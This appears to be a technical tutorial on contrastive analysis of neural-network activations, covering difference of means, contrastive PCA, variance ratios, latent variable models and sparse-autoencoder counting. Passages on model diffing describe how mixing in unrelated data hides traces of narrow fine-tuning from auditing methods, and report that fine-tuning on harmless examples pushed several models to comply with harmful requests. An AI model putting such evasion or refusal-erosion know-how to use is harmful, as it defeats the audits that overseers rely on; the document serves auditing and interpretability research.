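W_U h_hot − W_U h_cold = W_U (h_hot − h_cold)

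For instance, if "more" scores 9 for both prompts and "delicious" scores 4 for one and 1 for the other, "more" ranks higher in both readings. After subtraction, "more" scores 0 and "delicious" scores 3. Models normally rescale the activation before applying W_U, but Tuomi skipped this step and found that the top five tokens stayed the same.

The order of subtraction matters, since hot minus cold gave "fried", "crispy" and "delicious", while cold minus hot gave "grooming", "Paw" and "breeds". Tuomi then took the difference at each token and inside each layer to find where the distinction arises. The word "fried" first appeared at "dog", in the part of layer 4 that processes each token separately. In layer 5, an attention head, which moves information between tokens, carried food content from "dog" to "was".

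To test this account, Tuomi replaced single activations in the hot-dog run with the matching ones from the cold-dog run. Replacing the activation at "dog" in layer 2 changed the model's continuation from "too spicy for the child" to "panting heavily". In layer 20, the continuation still described spicy food after the same replacement, since the information had already moved to later tokens. Replacing the activation at "was" had no such effect in layer 2, but in layer 20 it changed the continuation to "shivering in the cold weather".

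The basic result held in two other small models. Food words appeared at "was" from layer 5 in Phi-2, layer 14 in Pythia-1.4B and layer 12 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The words varied, with "delicious" in Phi-2, "burgers" in Pythia and "flavor" in Qwen. The top tokens also varied among Tuomi's five networks with different starting weights. But in all 20 combinations of network and contrast, the difference favoured words for the intended concept over words for its opposite. Checking a distinction against a list of words chosen in advance is safer than interpreting the top-ranked tokens.

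When a word ranks low in the logit lens, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks the information. Food words ranked low at "dog" in Pythia and Qwen, but Tuomi trained a linear classifier on other food and animal nouns, and it classified the "dog" in "hot dog" as food with a probability of at least 0.99 in all three models. Unlike the logit lens, the classifier needs labelled examples, but it can detect information that the output vocabulary does not clearly express.

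### Narrowly fine-tuned models

Subtracting averages can also show how two versions of a network differ on the same text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* to find out what a model had been fine-tuned on without seeing the training data. The fine-tuned model's activations were the target, and the original model's were the background.

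They studied 33 model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known unusual property. The models came from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

| Training data | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents stating false facts | 20 | Wrong advice on baking cakes |
| Harmful advice in one field | 6 | Risky financial advice |
| Word-guessing games with a secret word | 6 | Hints about "leaf" |
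| Number sequences that transmit a preference | 1 | A liking for cats |

Minder and colleagues ran each pair of models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They recorded middle-layer activations for the first five tokens and averaged the difference between the two models at each position. Both models got identical text, which avoids the problems that first tokens cause when the two inputs differ.

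They read the averages with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt made of repeated words, such as "hello → hello", and records which token the model predicts next. Depending on the model and the type of training, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens at the best position were relevant to the fine-tuning. They also steered the models with the differences. When they asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered answer included "a cozy cat coffee".

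To measure how useful these readings were, the researchers gave them to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. Other agents could only chat with the two models. A grading model scored each description from 1 to 5. A 2 generally meant that the agent had found the broad subject, while a 4 or more required specific details.

| Agent | Questions allowed | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
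|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The percentages are shares of the 33 models, averaged over repeated runs. The agent that had the differences did far better with no questions than the agent without them, which could ask 50. The method was much better at finding the subject than the details, though, since most models still scored below 4.

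Why should a model trained on cake recipes carry a trace of cakes when it reads something else? Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can reduce its error by representing cakes all the time. They tested this by resetting the fine-tuned activation to the original model's value along the difference direction v:

h̃ = h_ft − (v · (h_ft − h_base)) v

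In all three models tested, this increased the error on the fine-tuning documents, so the trace was helping on those documents. On ordinary text it reduced the error in two of the models, as one would expect from overfitting. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, the error rose slightly, but resetting unrelated directions had a similar effect.

If overfitting is the cause, more varied training data should weaken the trace. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 false-fact documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text. Even 4,000 samples reduced the trace considerably. With 40,000 added samples, no agent averaged a score above 2. The Llama model lost most of its trace with only 4,000 samples, but it also learned the false facts less well. Some relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B even with 80,000 samples.

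They therefore warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic substitutes for models with broader training. When they compared base models with their chat versions, they found little or no readable trace of the chat training, although they had to use a public chat dataset in place of the real training data. A method that works on a model trained only on cake documents could fail on a commercial model whose training covered thousands of subjects. They advise researchers who build model organisms to mix in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the intended behaviour.

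Later work suggests that mixing hides the trace from this method more than it removes it. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) compares the two models' output logits instead of their activations. For each position in a sample of general text, it lists the tokens whose logits rose most after fine-tuning, then counts how often each token appears in these lists. Counting can pick up a small rise that recurs across many contexts, even if the token is never close to being the model's prediction. These counts turned up more relevant tokens than the activation differences did at every mixing ratio tested, including two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data.

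The type of added data may also matter. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that adding chat data only partly hid the traces in activation differences, and made them more visible in one model trained on the cake documents. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) concludes that the interpretability of such models depends strongly on how researchers train them, so a method's success on one set of test models is limited evidence about how it will perform on another.

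The logit lens assumes that a direction in a middle layer already has the meaning it would have at the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) avoids this assumption by first multiplying the difference by a Jacobian, a matrix that approximates how a small shift at one layer changes the final activation. The resulting words describe the shift's later effect.

### Differences that leave the average unchanged

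All these methods rely on a consistent shift, and averaging shrinks any difference that appears on only a few inputs. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to react to a rare phrase, and a coordinate that was always 0 becomes 10 on the 1% of inputs that contain it. The variance of that coordinate rises from 0 to 0.99, but its average rises by only 0.1, which is easy to overlook among thousands of coordinates.

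Differences in opposite directions can cancel completely. If a coordinate is +2 on half of the target, −2 on the other half, and 0 throughout the background, both averages are 0 and the difference of means has no component along it. More data or better matching will not change that. The variance along the coordinate does differ, at 4 in the target and 0 in the background.

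## Subtracting variances

Contrastive PCA can detect differences that leave the average unchanged, because it compares variances. It does this along every direction, including directions that combine many coordinates. For a direction v of length one, the target variance is vᵀC_T v and the background variance is vᵀC_B v. The method finds the v that maximises:

vᵀC_T v − α vᵀC_B v = vᵀ(C_T − αC_B)v

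The contrast weight α is zero or positive, and it sets how heavily background variance counts against a direction.

Because v has a fixed length, the gradient of this expression at the maximum must be a multiple of the gradient of vᵀv. Calling the multiple λ gives:

(C_T − αC_B)v = λv

So v is an eigenvector of C_T − αC_B. Multiplying both sides by vᵀ shows that the expression equals λ at v, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The best direction at right angles to it is the eigenvector with the second largest eigenvalue, and so on. Eigenvalues can be negative here, unlike in ordinary PCA. A negative eigenvalue means that α times the background variance exceeds the target variance along that eigenvector.

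For a given α, the algorithm of Abid and colleagues has five steps:

1. Subtract from each set its own mean.
2. Compute the covariance matrices C_T and C_B.
3. Form the matrix C_T − αC_B.
4. Find its eigenvectors and keep the k with the largest eigenvalues, typically two.
5. Project the target activations onto these directions and look for clusters or trends.

The first step removes any difference in means, so contrastive PCA can't detect a shift that is the same on every target input. The researcher chooses k, perhaps using an estimate of the contrastive dimension. *Capturing patterns of variation unique to a specific dataset* gives a procedure that works directly on the data instead of building the covariance matrices. Its memory use grows with the number of inputs times the number of dimensions, rather than with the square of the number of dimensions, which helps when there are far fewer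 inputs than dimensions.

### An example with three axes

Suppose the activations vary along three uncorrelated axes. The first is writing style, which varies a lot in both the target and background sets. The second is the behaviour we want to study, which varies mainly in the target set. The third has hardly any variance in either set. The last four columns give the target variance minus α times the background variance.

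| Axis | Target variance | Background variance | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 3 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 | −17 | −80 |
| Behaviour | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −2 |
| Near-empty | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.01 |

Ordinary PCA (α = 0) ranks style first. Style and behaviour tie when 10 − 9α = 3 − 0.5α, at α ≈ 0.82. Behaviour and the near-empty axis tie when 3 − 0.5α = 0.02 − 0.001α, at α ≈ 5.97. Contrastive PCA therefore ranks behaviour first for α between about 0.82 and 5.97, and the near-empty axis first for any larger α. A fourth axis with a variance of 5 in both sets would never rank first.

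The near-empty axis is enriched, with 20 times as much variance in the target as in the background. But it accounts for only 0.15% of the target variance, and small errors in measuring its background variance of 0.001 can change the result a lot. The axis could still matter to the network, because later layers can amplify a small signal. Its rank at high α is weak evidence that it does, because the rank comes almost entirely from the lack of background variance.

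### Choosing the contrast weight

There is a theoretical reason to choose α = 1. *An Online Algorithm for Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (Golkar, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2022) considers data in which each target input is signal plus noise and each background input is noise alone. If the signal and noise are uncorrelated, then C_T = C_signal + C_noise and C_B = C_noise, so subtracting with α = 1 leaves exactly C_signal.

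They found that larger values of α often work better, but they know of no theory that explains why. One possible reason is that real backgrounds match the target imperfectly. If style had a target variance of 12 instead of 10, subtracting with α = 1 would leave 3 for style and 2.5 for behaviour, so style would rank first. With α = 1.2, style would have 1.2 and behaviour 2.4, so behaviour would rank first. A somewhat larger α thus compensates for shared structure that varies more in the target.

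As α grows without limit, so does the penalty on any direction with background variance. If the background has no variance along some directions, contrastive PCA becomes ordinary PCA on the target within the space of those directions. If the background has some variance along every direction, the method returns the direction with the least background variance, regardless of the target's variance there.

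Small samples make this limit misleading. With 1,000 background inputs and 4,000 dimensions, the measured background variance is exactly zero in a subspace of at least 3,001 dimensions, because 1,000 centred points can span at most 999. With a very large α, the method would choose directions from this subspace even if more data would show plenty of background variance there.

Abid and colleagues run the algorithm for 40 values of α between 0.1 and 1,000, each about 27% larger than the one before, rather than choosing a single value. They then compare the resulting subspaces by multiplying the cosines of their principal angles. The product is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 if any direction in one is perpendicular to the whole of the other. A clustering algorithm groups similar subspaces, and the user sees one representative plot from each group, usually three in all.

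If we keep one direction in the three-axis example, 9 of the 40 values give the style axis, 9 give the behaviour axis and 22 give the near-empty axis. With three groups, the user would see all three axes. The procedure makes us less likely to miss the useful setting, but we still have to recognise it, which is harder for activations than for pictures.

They also define a direction as most contrastive if no other direction has more target variance without also having more background variance, or less background variance without also having less target variance. They prove that varying α from zero to infinity finds all of these directions and no others. All three axes in the example meet the definition, including the near-empty one, so the theorem doesn't help us choose α.

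### Ratios of variance

Dividing the variances removes the need for α. The ratio vᵀC_T v / vᵀC_B v is largest for the top solution of a generalised eigenvalue problem:

C_T v = λC_B v

Here λ is the variance ratio, which equals the signal-to-noise ratio plus 1 in the signal-and-noise model above. In earlier work on brain recordings, de Oliveira and colleagues use a symmetric form, (T − B)/(T + B), where T and B are the target and background variances. It ranges from −1 to 1. Swapping the two datasets only changes its sign, so the same analysis also finds directions with more variance in the background. Golkar and colleagues instead divide the target variance by the background variance plus a constant.

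| Axis | T/B | (T − B)/(T + B) | T/(B + 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 1.11 | 0.05 | 1.10 |
| Behaviour | 6 | 0.71 | 5.0 |
| Near-empty | 20 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The plain ratio and the symmetric form both rank the near-empty axis first. They always rank single directions in the same order. Dividing the top and bottom of the symmetric form by B gives (r − 1)/(r + 1), which rises whenever the plain ratio r = T/B rises. Hawke and colleagues list another variant, (T − B)/B, which equals r − 1 and so gives the same ranking. None of these forms depends on the absolute size of the variances.

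The added constant barely affects style or behaviour, but it makes the denominator for the near-empty axis about a hundred times larger. The behaviour would rank first with any constant between about 0.0023 and 3.1.

This version finds the top direction of contrastive PCA for a particular α. If the largest value of T/(B + c) is r, then T − rB − rc is zero for the best direction and zero or negative for every other. Since rc is the same for all directions of length one, the best direction also maximises T − rB, which makes it the top direction of contrastive PCA with α = r. In the example, adding 0.1 gives α = 5.0, which is inside the useful range, while the plain ratio gives α = 20, which is well outside it. Both ratios set α automatically, and the added constant keeps it from growing too large.

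The plain ratio is also unreliable with small samples. Solving for it normally requires inverting C_B, which is impossible if the background has no measured variance along some direction. Even with enough inputs to invert the matrix, the smallest measured variances are too low. For example, with 8,000 independent background inputs in 4,000 dimensions and a true variance of 1 in every direction, the smallest measured variance should be about 0.09, according to random-matrix theory. The ratio can then be high along a direction only because its measured background variance is low by chance.

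*Capturing patterns of variation unique to a specific dataset* presents unique component analysis, which also sets α automatically. The method rescales every coordinate in each dataset to have a variance of 1, then finds the direction with the most target variance among those whose background variance is at most 1. With several backgrounds, it gives each its own limit and weight instead of pooling them. On protein data from mice with and without Down syndrome, this method and contrastive PCA separated the two groups clearly, while the plain ratio did less well. However, the rescaling removes changes in how much each coordinate varies alone, so the method detects only changes in how coordinates vary together. If the three axes in the example were coordinates, all of them would have a variance of 1 in both datasets, and the method could not tell them apart.

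### Digits on grass

Anyone can check the answer in the digits-on-grass demonstration by eye. Abid and colleagues converted the photographs to greyscale and cut out patches of 28 × 28 pixels, so each image is a point in 784 dimensions, one per pixel. The target and background each contained 5,000 images.

With α = 2, the first two contrastive directions separated the zeros from the ones without using any labels. Ordinary PCA had failed to separate them because its first component gave most weight to pixels at the far left of the image, where there is only grass. The first contrastive direction gave most weight to the centre, where the digits are. An image of a one rebuilt from only ten contrastive directions showed the digit clearly, with almost all the grass gone.

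This is strong evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, but the task suits it unusually well. The background contains no digits, and its grass comes from the same kind of photograph as the target's. The experimenters also knew which two clusters to look for.

Golkar and colleagues used a similar task, with digits on photographs of natural scenes, to test how much the settings matter. They rescaled α to run from 0 to 1 and wrote their own constant as (1 − β)/β, with β on the same range. Their method separated the digits over a much wider part of that range than contrastive PCA did. The same was true on an artificial dataset and on the mouse proteins.

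Even if many values of β work on one dataset, β may be hard to choose on another, because the constant depends on the units. In the three-axis example, the useful values of β run from 0.24 to almost 1. Dividing every activation by ten shrinks all the variances by a factor of 100 and narrows the useful range to between 0.97 and 1. The useful values of α don't change. Setting the constant as a fraction of the average background variance avoids this problem. In the example, the constant of 0.1 is about 3% of that average.

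Another experiment by Abid and colleagues is relevant because some coordinates of a network's activations are much larger than others. The target data were readings from 23 body-sensor channels while a person did two kinds of exercise, and the background data were readings from the same person lying still. Ordinary PCA did not separate the exercises, because a few very noisy channels dominated it. The usual remedy is to rescale every channel to the same variance, but this magnifies channels that contain almost no signal. Contrastive PCA separated the exercises without rescaling, because the noise was present in both sets and largely cancelled.

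These methods all produce straight directions. Abid and colleagues also give a version for curved structure, and probabilistic versions can handle missing data.

### Filtering a steering direction

In language models, a contrast of variances can remove confounds from a difference of means. The method of Xenos and colleagues, Contrastive Covariance Steering, does this for a model with several labelled classes of text, such as texts expressing different emotions. It averages the class means to get a grand mean μ_G, and measures the displacement of each class from it, δ_c = μ_c − μ_G. It then computes a scatter matrix for each class:

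S_c = Σ_c + δ_c δ_cᵀ

Here Σ_c is the covariance within the class. The second term adds the class's displacement, so a direction can have high scatter because the class varies along it or because the class mean lies far along it. This differs from contrastive PCA, which centres each set on its own mean and so loses the displacement. For the target class t, the method forms:

A_t = S_t − r × (average scatter of the other classes)

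The weight r has the same role as α. The method projects the displacement δ_t onto the span of the top k eigenvectors of A_t and uses the result as the steering direction.

Suppose that ten other classes replace the single background in the earlier example of flattery confounded with politics, while the proportions and averages stay the same. Within every class, the flattery coordinate has a variance of 0.5 and is independent of the politics coordinate. Before filtering, the displacement still has a cosine of 0.27 with flattery. Keeping one eigenvector with r = 1 raises the cosine only to 0.32, because the displacement towards politics gives the politics coordinate a scatter of 12.4 in the target, against 4.1 in the other classes. With r = 10, the penalty on politics is large enough to raise the cosine to 0.99.

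The effect of the displacement also depends on the number of other classes. With only one other class, the grand mean lies halfway between the two, so the displacement adds the same amount to both scatter matrices. It cancels at r = 1 and counts against the wanted direction at any larger r. With ten other classes that share a mean, the displacement adds 100 times as much to the target's scatter as to theirs. This may partly explain why, in a test on 20 concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench, adding 5 to 10 other concepts to the comparison improved steering markedly over using a single concept-free class. The score was highest with 20 added concepts and fell with 50.

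The test with a planted topic, described earlier, supports the idea that filtering removes confounds. On the skewed data, the filter raised the score from 0.306 to 0.543. Xenos and colleagues also removed the topic direction explicitly, using topic labels, and got 0.583. The filter achieved most of that improvement without topic labels, though it did need concept labels.

They then compared their method with six other activation-steering methods, on three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters and four benchmarks. Their method scored best in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The table shows some results for Gemma-2-9B. AxBench scores run from 0 to 2, and the others from 0 to 100.

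| Method | TruthfulQA | AxBench | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Difference of means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Filtered, k = 32 and r = 1 | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| Filtered, tuned | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |

Prompting, which means asking the model to include the concept, still scored higher than steering on AxBench for all three models. Steering did better in long conversations, though that test used only five concepts. Over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 93% to 80% with filtered steering, and from 91% to 71% with prompting.

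A language model scored most of these outputs, so Xenos and colleagues asked 23 people to rate 296 AxBench responses from five of the methods. The people ranked the methods in the same order as the model did, although most responses had only one rater.

The filter itself accounts for much of the improvement. On AxBench, it added 0.28 to 0.36 points to an ordinary difference of means and 0.17 to 0.19 to the displacement from the grand mean. It is less clear how much of this comes from subtracting the other classes. When the subtraction weight r is 0, nothing is subtracted, and the filter keeps the directions with the most target scatter. Tuning chose r = 0 for 5 of the 21 combinations of emotion and model, but for only 8 of 150 on AxBench, so subtraction seems more useful for AxBench's varied topics than for emotions. The best r ranged from 0 to 300 across concepts, and a researcher needs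 a way to score the steered outputs to find it.

### An aligned model against its base version

Contrastive PCA can also compare two versions of a network on the same inputs. Lee, Lee and colleagues used it in *SKIN-DEEP* (2026) to study how training changes a model's response to harmful requests. They ran 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless instructions, matched for length, through an aligned model and the base model it came from. They used the aligned model's activations as the target and the base model's as the background.

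In this design, a difference between harmful and harmless prompts appears as variance. If two equally sized groups lie a distance D apart along some direction, their separation adds D²/4 to the variance. For example, if the variance within each group is 1 and training increases the distance between them from 1 to 3, the total variance rises from 1.25 to 3.25, so the direction is enriched in the aligned model.

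To measure the separation, Lee and colleagues found the top direction using half of the prompts and projected the other half onto it. They report Cohen's d, the distance between the two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. It was 3.23 for Llama-3.1-8B, 2.97 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 2.88 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.71 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. The lowest value among 14 models was 1.69. If the scores are bell-shaped, a d of 3 means that a threshold halfway between the groups puts about 7% of prompts on the wrong side. Separation was only slightly weaker on new prompts than on those used to find the direction, so it is unlikely to be an accident of the sample.

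It is less certain that the directions show what alignment added, because the analysis used α = 100. Lee and colleagues tried eight values between 1 and 1,000 and chose the one that best let a classifier tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. With α = 100, a direction gets a positive score only if its variance in the aligned model is more than 100 times its variance in the base model. The direction in the example above, whose variance rose from 1.25 to 3.25, would score 3.25 − 125 = −121.75. A direction with a variance of 0.01 in both models would score 0.01 − 1 = −0.99 and rank far above it, even though its variance did not increase. Unless some directions have ratios above 100, the method mainly selects directions with low variance in the base model.

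The held-out separation can't rule this out, because Cohen's d doesn't depend on scale. Two groups 0.3 apart with a standard deviation of 0.1 also have a d of 3. Tuning α with labels makes the chosen direction more likely to separate the prompts, but the base model may separate them along that direction just as well.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* found a related problem in a method that looks for a direction representing truth. One part of the method's training objective rewards directions along which the scores of a statement and its negation cancel. Along a low-variance direction, both scores are close to zero, so they nearly cancel whatever the direction represents. With only this part of the objective, average accuracy on five datasets was between 60% and 70%, compared with 87% to 100% for the full method. The paper's remedy was to measure cancellation relative to the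 variance along the direction.

Some evidence also suggests that the directions found by Lee and colleagues are not just directions of low variance. They compared the top five with the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, which earlier work had linked to refusal. With each model's chat format, this refusal direction lay within 20° of the space spanned by the top five in five of eight models. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction would typically be about 88° away. In a separate analysis of the four models named above, the top direction alone matched less well, with an average cosine across layers of between 0.10 and 0.33. Comparing the aligned and base variances along each direction would show directly whether that direction is enriched.

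Lee and colleagues combine these measurements into a fragility score, which they intend as a sign of how easily later training will weaken a model's refusals:

score = Σ (ℓ/L) × |d_ℓ| × (1 − |cos_ℓ|)

The sum runs over the layers ℓ = 1 to L, where d_ℓ is the separation along the top contrastive direction at layer ℓ and cos_ℓ is the cosine between that direction and the refusal direction. A layer halfway through the network with d = 3 and a cosine of 0.2 adds 0.5 × 3 × 0.8 = 1.2. The score is high when harmful and harmless prompts separate strongly in late layers along a direction unlike the refusal direction. The choice of α directly affects the score. If a large α selects a low-variance direction unrelated to refusal, the cosine is close to zero, so the last factor is close to 1 and has little effect.

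To test the score, they fine-tuned seven models on up to 200 harmless examples and measured how often each then complied with harmful requests. Five of the models had rarely complied before fine-tuning.

| Model | Fragility score | Before | After 5 examples | After 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 2.285 | 4% | 80% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1.899 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.670 | 0% | 4% | 100% |
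| Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.468 | 4% | 2% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.315 | 2% | 0% | 68% |

Gemma had the lowest score and was the only model below 100% after 200 examples, averaging 68% over three runs. Even if the score were unrelated to fragility, the one exception would have a one-in-five chance of being the lowest-scoring model. Gemma had also reached 100% with between 10 and 150 examples, so it did not resist the training consistently. The results after five examples offer a little more support because only the highest-scoring model changed much, but the changes in the other four do not follow the order of their scores. Lee and colleagues describe the result as an association in a small group of models, not a calibrated forecast.

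## Learning shared and specific features separately

Contrastive PCA finds one set of directions and relies on the contrast weight to keep shared variation out of them. Other methods also model the shared variation, with one group of latents for variation that occurs in both the target and background data and another for variation that occurs only in the target.

The simplest of these is the contrastive latent variable model, which dates from 2019. Hawke and colleagues write it as follows, where x is a target activation and y is a background activation:

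x = Sz + Wt + μ_x + ε

y = Sz + μ_y + ε

The shared latents z vary in both sets, and the columns of S are the directions along which they change the activations. The specific latents t occur only in the target, and the columns of W are their directions. The noise ε has variance σ² in every direction. Each set has its own mean, so a constant shift between the sets does not affect t. If the latents are independent with variance 1, the covariance matrices are:

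C_T = SSᵀ + WWᵀ + σ²I

C_B = SSᵀ + σ²I

The two covariance matrices differ by WWᵀ, so if the model is correct, contrastive PCA with α = 1 finds the same directions. To fit the model, the researcher chooses how many columns S and W have, and an algorithm searches for the values that make both datasets most probable. But this probability depends on relative changes in variance, so the fit favours directions with a high variance ratio. The noise term acts much like the constant that Golkar and colleagues add to the denominator. In the earlier three-axis example, W would capture the behaviour axis, with a ratio of 6, before the style axis, with a ratio of 1.1. If the estimated noise variance were 0.1, the near-empty axis would have less variance than that in both datasets, and the model would treat it as noise.

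In *Probabilistic Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, Li, Jones and Engelhardt (2021) instead use a single set of directions and maximise the target's likelihood divided by the background's likelihood raised to the power γ. As the noise goes to zero, their method becomes contrastive PCA.

The contrastive variational autoencoder, also from 2019, replaces S and W with a neural network f, so the input can depend nonlinearly on the latents. The network rebuilds a target input from both groups of latents, as f(t, z), and a background input from the shared group alone, as f(0, z). Two encoder networks estimate t and z from the input. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the information the latents carry, measured by how far their distributions are from a standard normal distribution. With digits on grass, the shared latents have to describe the grass, because the network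 rebuilds the background images from them alone. The specific latents are then meant to describe the digits.

Hawke and colleagues ran six contrastive methods on this task, and all six separated the zeros from the ones reasonably well. The task is therefore too easy to show whether the more flexible models are worth the extra effort.

### Leakage

Shared content can end up in the specific latents, or specific content in the shared ones, and both errors are examples of leakage.

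In the linear model, leakage can come from an imperfect background. If style has a variance of 12 in the target and 9 in the background, the shared latents can't account for the extra 3. With two specific latents, the model would use one for behaviour and the other for style. Having too few shared latents can also cause leakage. Suppose there are three shared directions but S has only two columns, and the third shared direction has a variance of 5 in both sets. If W has one column and the truly specific direction has a variance of 3, using that column for the shared direction makes the target data more probable, so the specific latent describes something that both sets contain.

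The autoencoder can leak even with a perfect background and enough latents, because its objective doesn't measure what each group of latents contains. Suppose that every image has a grass brightness and that target images also have a digit. In the intended solution, z carries the brightness and t carries the digit. At least two other solutions get about the same score:

- On target images, t carries both the brightness and the digit, and z carries random noise. The network f reads the brightness from t when t is not zero, and from z when it is.
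- On target images, z carries both, and t carries random noise. Because t is almost never exactly zero on the target, f can tell that it should read a digit from z. On background images, the part of z reserved for the digit is random noise, which f ignores.

All three solutions rebuild the images equally well. They also incur the same penalty, because the same information adds the same amount to it in either group and random noise adds nothing. In the first alternative, a plot of t would mix digits with brightness, and in the second it would show no pattern. Training may still tend towards the intended solution, since z has to encode brightness for the background anyway and f can reuse it. But this depends on how the network learns, and the objective does not guarantee it.

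One remedy is to add penalties. *Moment Matching Deep Contrastive Latent Variable Models* adds one that pushes z towards the same distribution on both sets, and another that pushes the encoder for t to output zero on background inputs. The second penalty discourages the first alternative above, because an encoder that reads brightness from target images would probably read it from background images too. Both penalties could still allow the second alternative if the digit part of z has the same distribution as the noise that replaces it on the background. *Separating common from salient patterns with Contrastive Representation Learning* penalises the mutual information between the groups, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. This discourages encoding the same content in both groups, but each alternative above encodes the content in only one.

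Another remedy is to train in two stages. *Feature Selection in the Contrastive Analysis Setting* first trains an encoder on background data alone and then freezes it. The second stage selects a small set of input features, such as individual genes, that best reconstructs the target data when combined with the encoder's output. The encoder never learns to represent digits, and a feature that its output already covers adds little to the reconstruction. Some information about a digit can still leak into the encoder's output, because the digit changes the encoder's input pixels.

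Leakage is fairly easy to test for if labels are available. One can train a classifier to predict a shared property, such as prompt length, from the specific latents, and another to predict a target-specific property from the shared latents. Both should do no better than chance unless the two properties are correlated in the target. The test is worth repeating with different numbers of latents, because Hawke and colleagues found that papers introducing these methods give little guidance on such settings.

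### Counting latents in a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder makes it possible to compare datasets without training a new model for each comparison. Its dictionary of latents already exists, so one can count how often each latent is active in the target and in the background. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a toolkit around this idea. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads each document, and the toolkit records which of 65,536 latents are active on at least one token. Each latent then gets a score:

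score = share of target documents − highest share in any other set

If a latent is active in 40% of target documents and in 10%, 15% and 35% of the documents in three other sets, its score is 40 − 35 = 5 percentage points. Subtracting the average of the other sets would give 20 points, even though the latent is active almost as often in one of them as in the target.

The toolkit keeps latents that score above 3 points, up to a maximum of the 200 highest-scoring. For each one, a second language model writes a new label after reading ten texts in which the latent is active and ten in which it is not. The model then merges the labels into at most ten hypotheses, such as "this response asks the user for more context". A language model judge then checks every document for the property each hypothesis describes.

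The toolkit finds differences in text as Llama represents it. If another model wrote the text, the result describes that model's behaviour, not its internal activity. To study that activity, one would apply the same counting to an autoencoder trained on the other model's activations.

Jiang and colleagues first tested the method on known differences between datasets. In one test, the target dataset contained film descriptions from a single genre. In the other, it contained chat responses that GPT-4o had rewritten in one of 13 tones. GPT-5 compared the labels of the top five latents with the true difference, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 otherwise. The latents averaged 0.75 on films and 0.80 on tones. When GPT-5 instead read both datasets directly and described the main difference in a sentence, its descriptions scored 0.90 on films and 0.78 on tones. Asking a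 language model can therefore work at least as well for a simple comparison of two datasets.

When the comparison involved many models, the judge confirmed a larger share of the hypotheses from latents than of those from either of two baselines. In comparisons between two sets, the shares were similar. In both baselines, a language model listed the differences between responses to the same prompt, then either summarised or clustered them. For the many-model comparisons, Jiang and colleagues collected responses to 1,000 chat prompts from ten models and looked for what was distinctive about three of them. Grok-4 asked for more context 46 percentage points more often than the next model, GPT-5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with an eager phrase such as "Of course!" 51 points more often than the next model.

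The judge's standard was low, because a hypothesis counted as confirmed if the property was more than 1 percentage point more common in the target. Suppose that two models each show some property in half of their responses. With 1,000 independent responses from each, the first model would still appear to lead by more than 1 point about a third of the time. Chance could therefore explain some of the small differences, but not those of 40 or 50 points.

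Counting latents also used fewer tokens. The table gives the number each method needed to generate its hypotheses, in millions.

| Comparison | Latents | Summarised differences | Clustered differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model against nine others | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Evaluation or deployment prompt against none | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

The saving is largest with many models, because Llama processes each response only once, while the baselines process the responses again for every comparison. The figures exclude training the autoencoder, which already existed.

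A dictionary can only reveal differences that its latents represent. The toolkit reused existing labels for 61,521 of the latents. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the rest may be missing because Goodfire, the company that released the autoencoder, had removed many harmful features. A search for harmful content with this dictionary could therefore miss the relevant latents.

### Difference, ratio and significance

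The toolkit ranks latents by the difference between the share of target documents and the share of background documents in which each latent is active. One could also rank them by enrichment, the ratio of the two shares, and the two rankings can disagree. Suppose latent A is active in 60% of target documents and 50% of background documents, while latent B is active in 2% and 0.1%. A ranks higher by difference (10 percentage points versus 1.9), but B ranks higher by enrichment (20 versus 1.2).

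| Score | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 10 points | 1.9 points |
| Ratio | 1.2 | 20 |
| z-score, 1,000 documents a side | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| z-score, 2,000 documents a side | 6.4 | 5.9 |

A ranks first by difference, and B ranks first by ratio. A might be a formatting habit that is slightly more common in the target, and B a rare behaviour that almost never occurs elsewhere. The toolkit would discard B because 1.9 points is below its threshold of 3, which is the wrong choice for someone looking for rare but serious behaviour.

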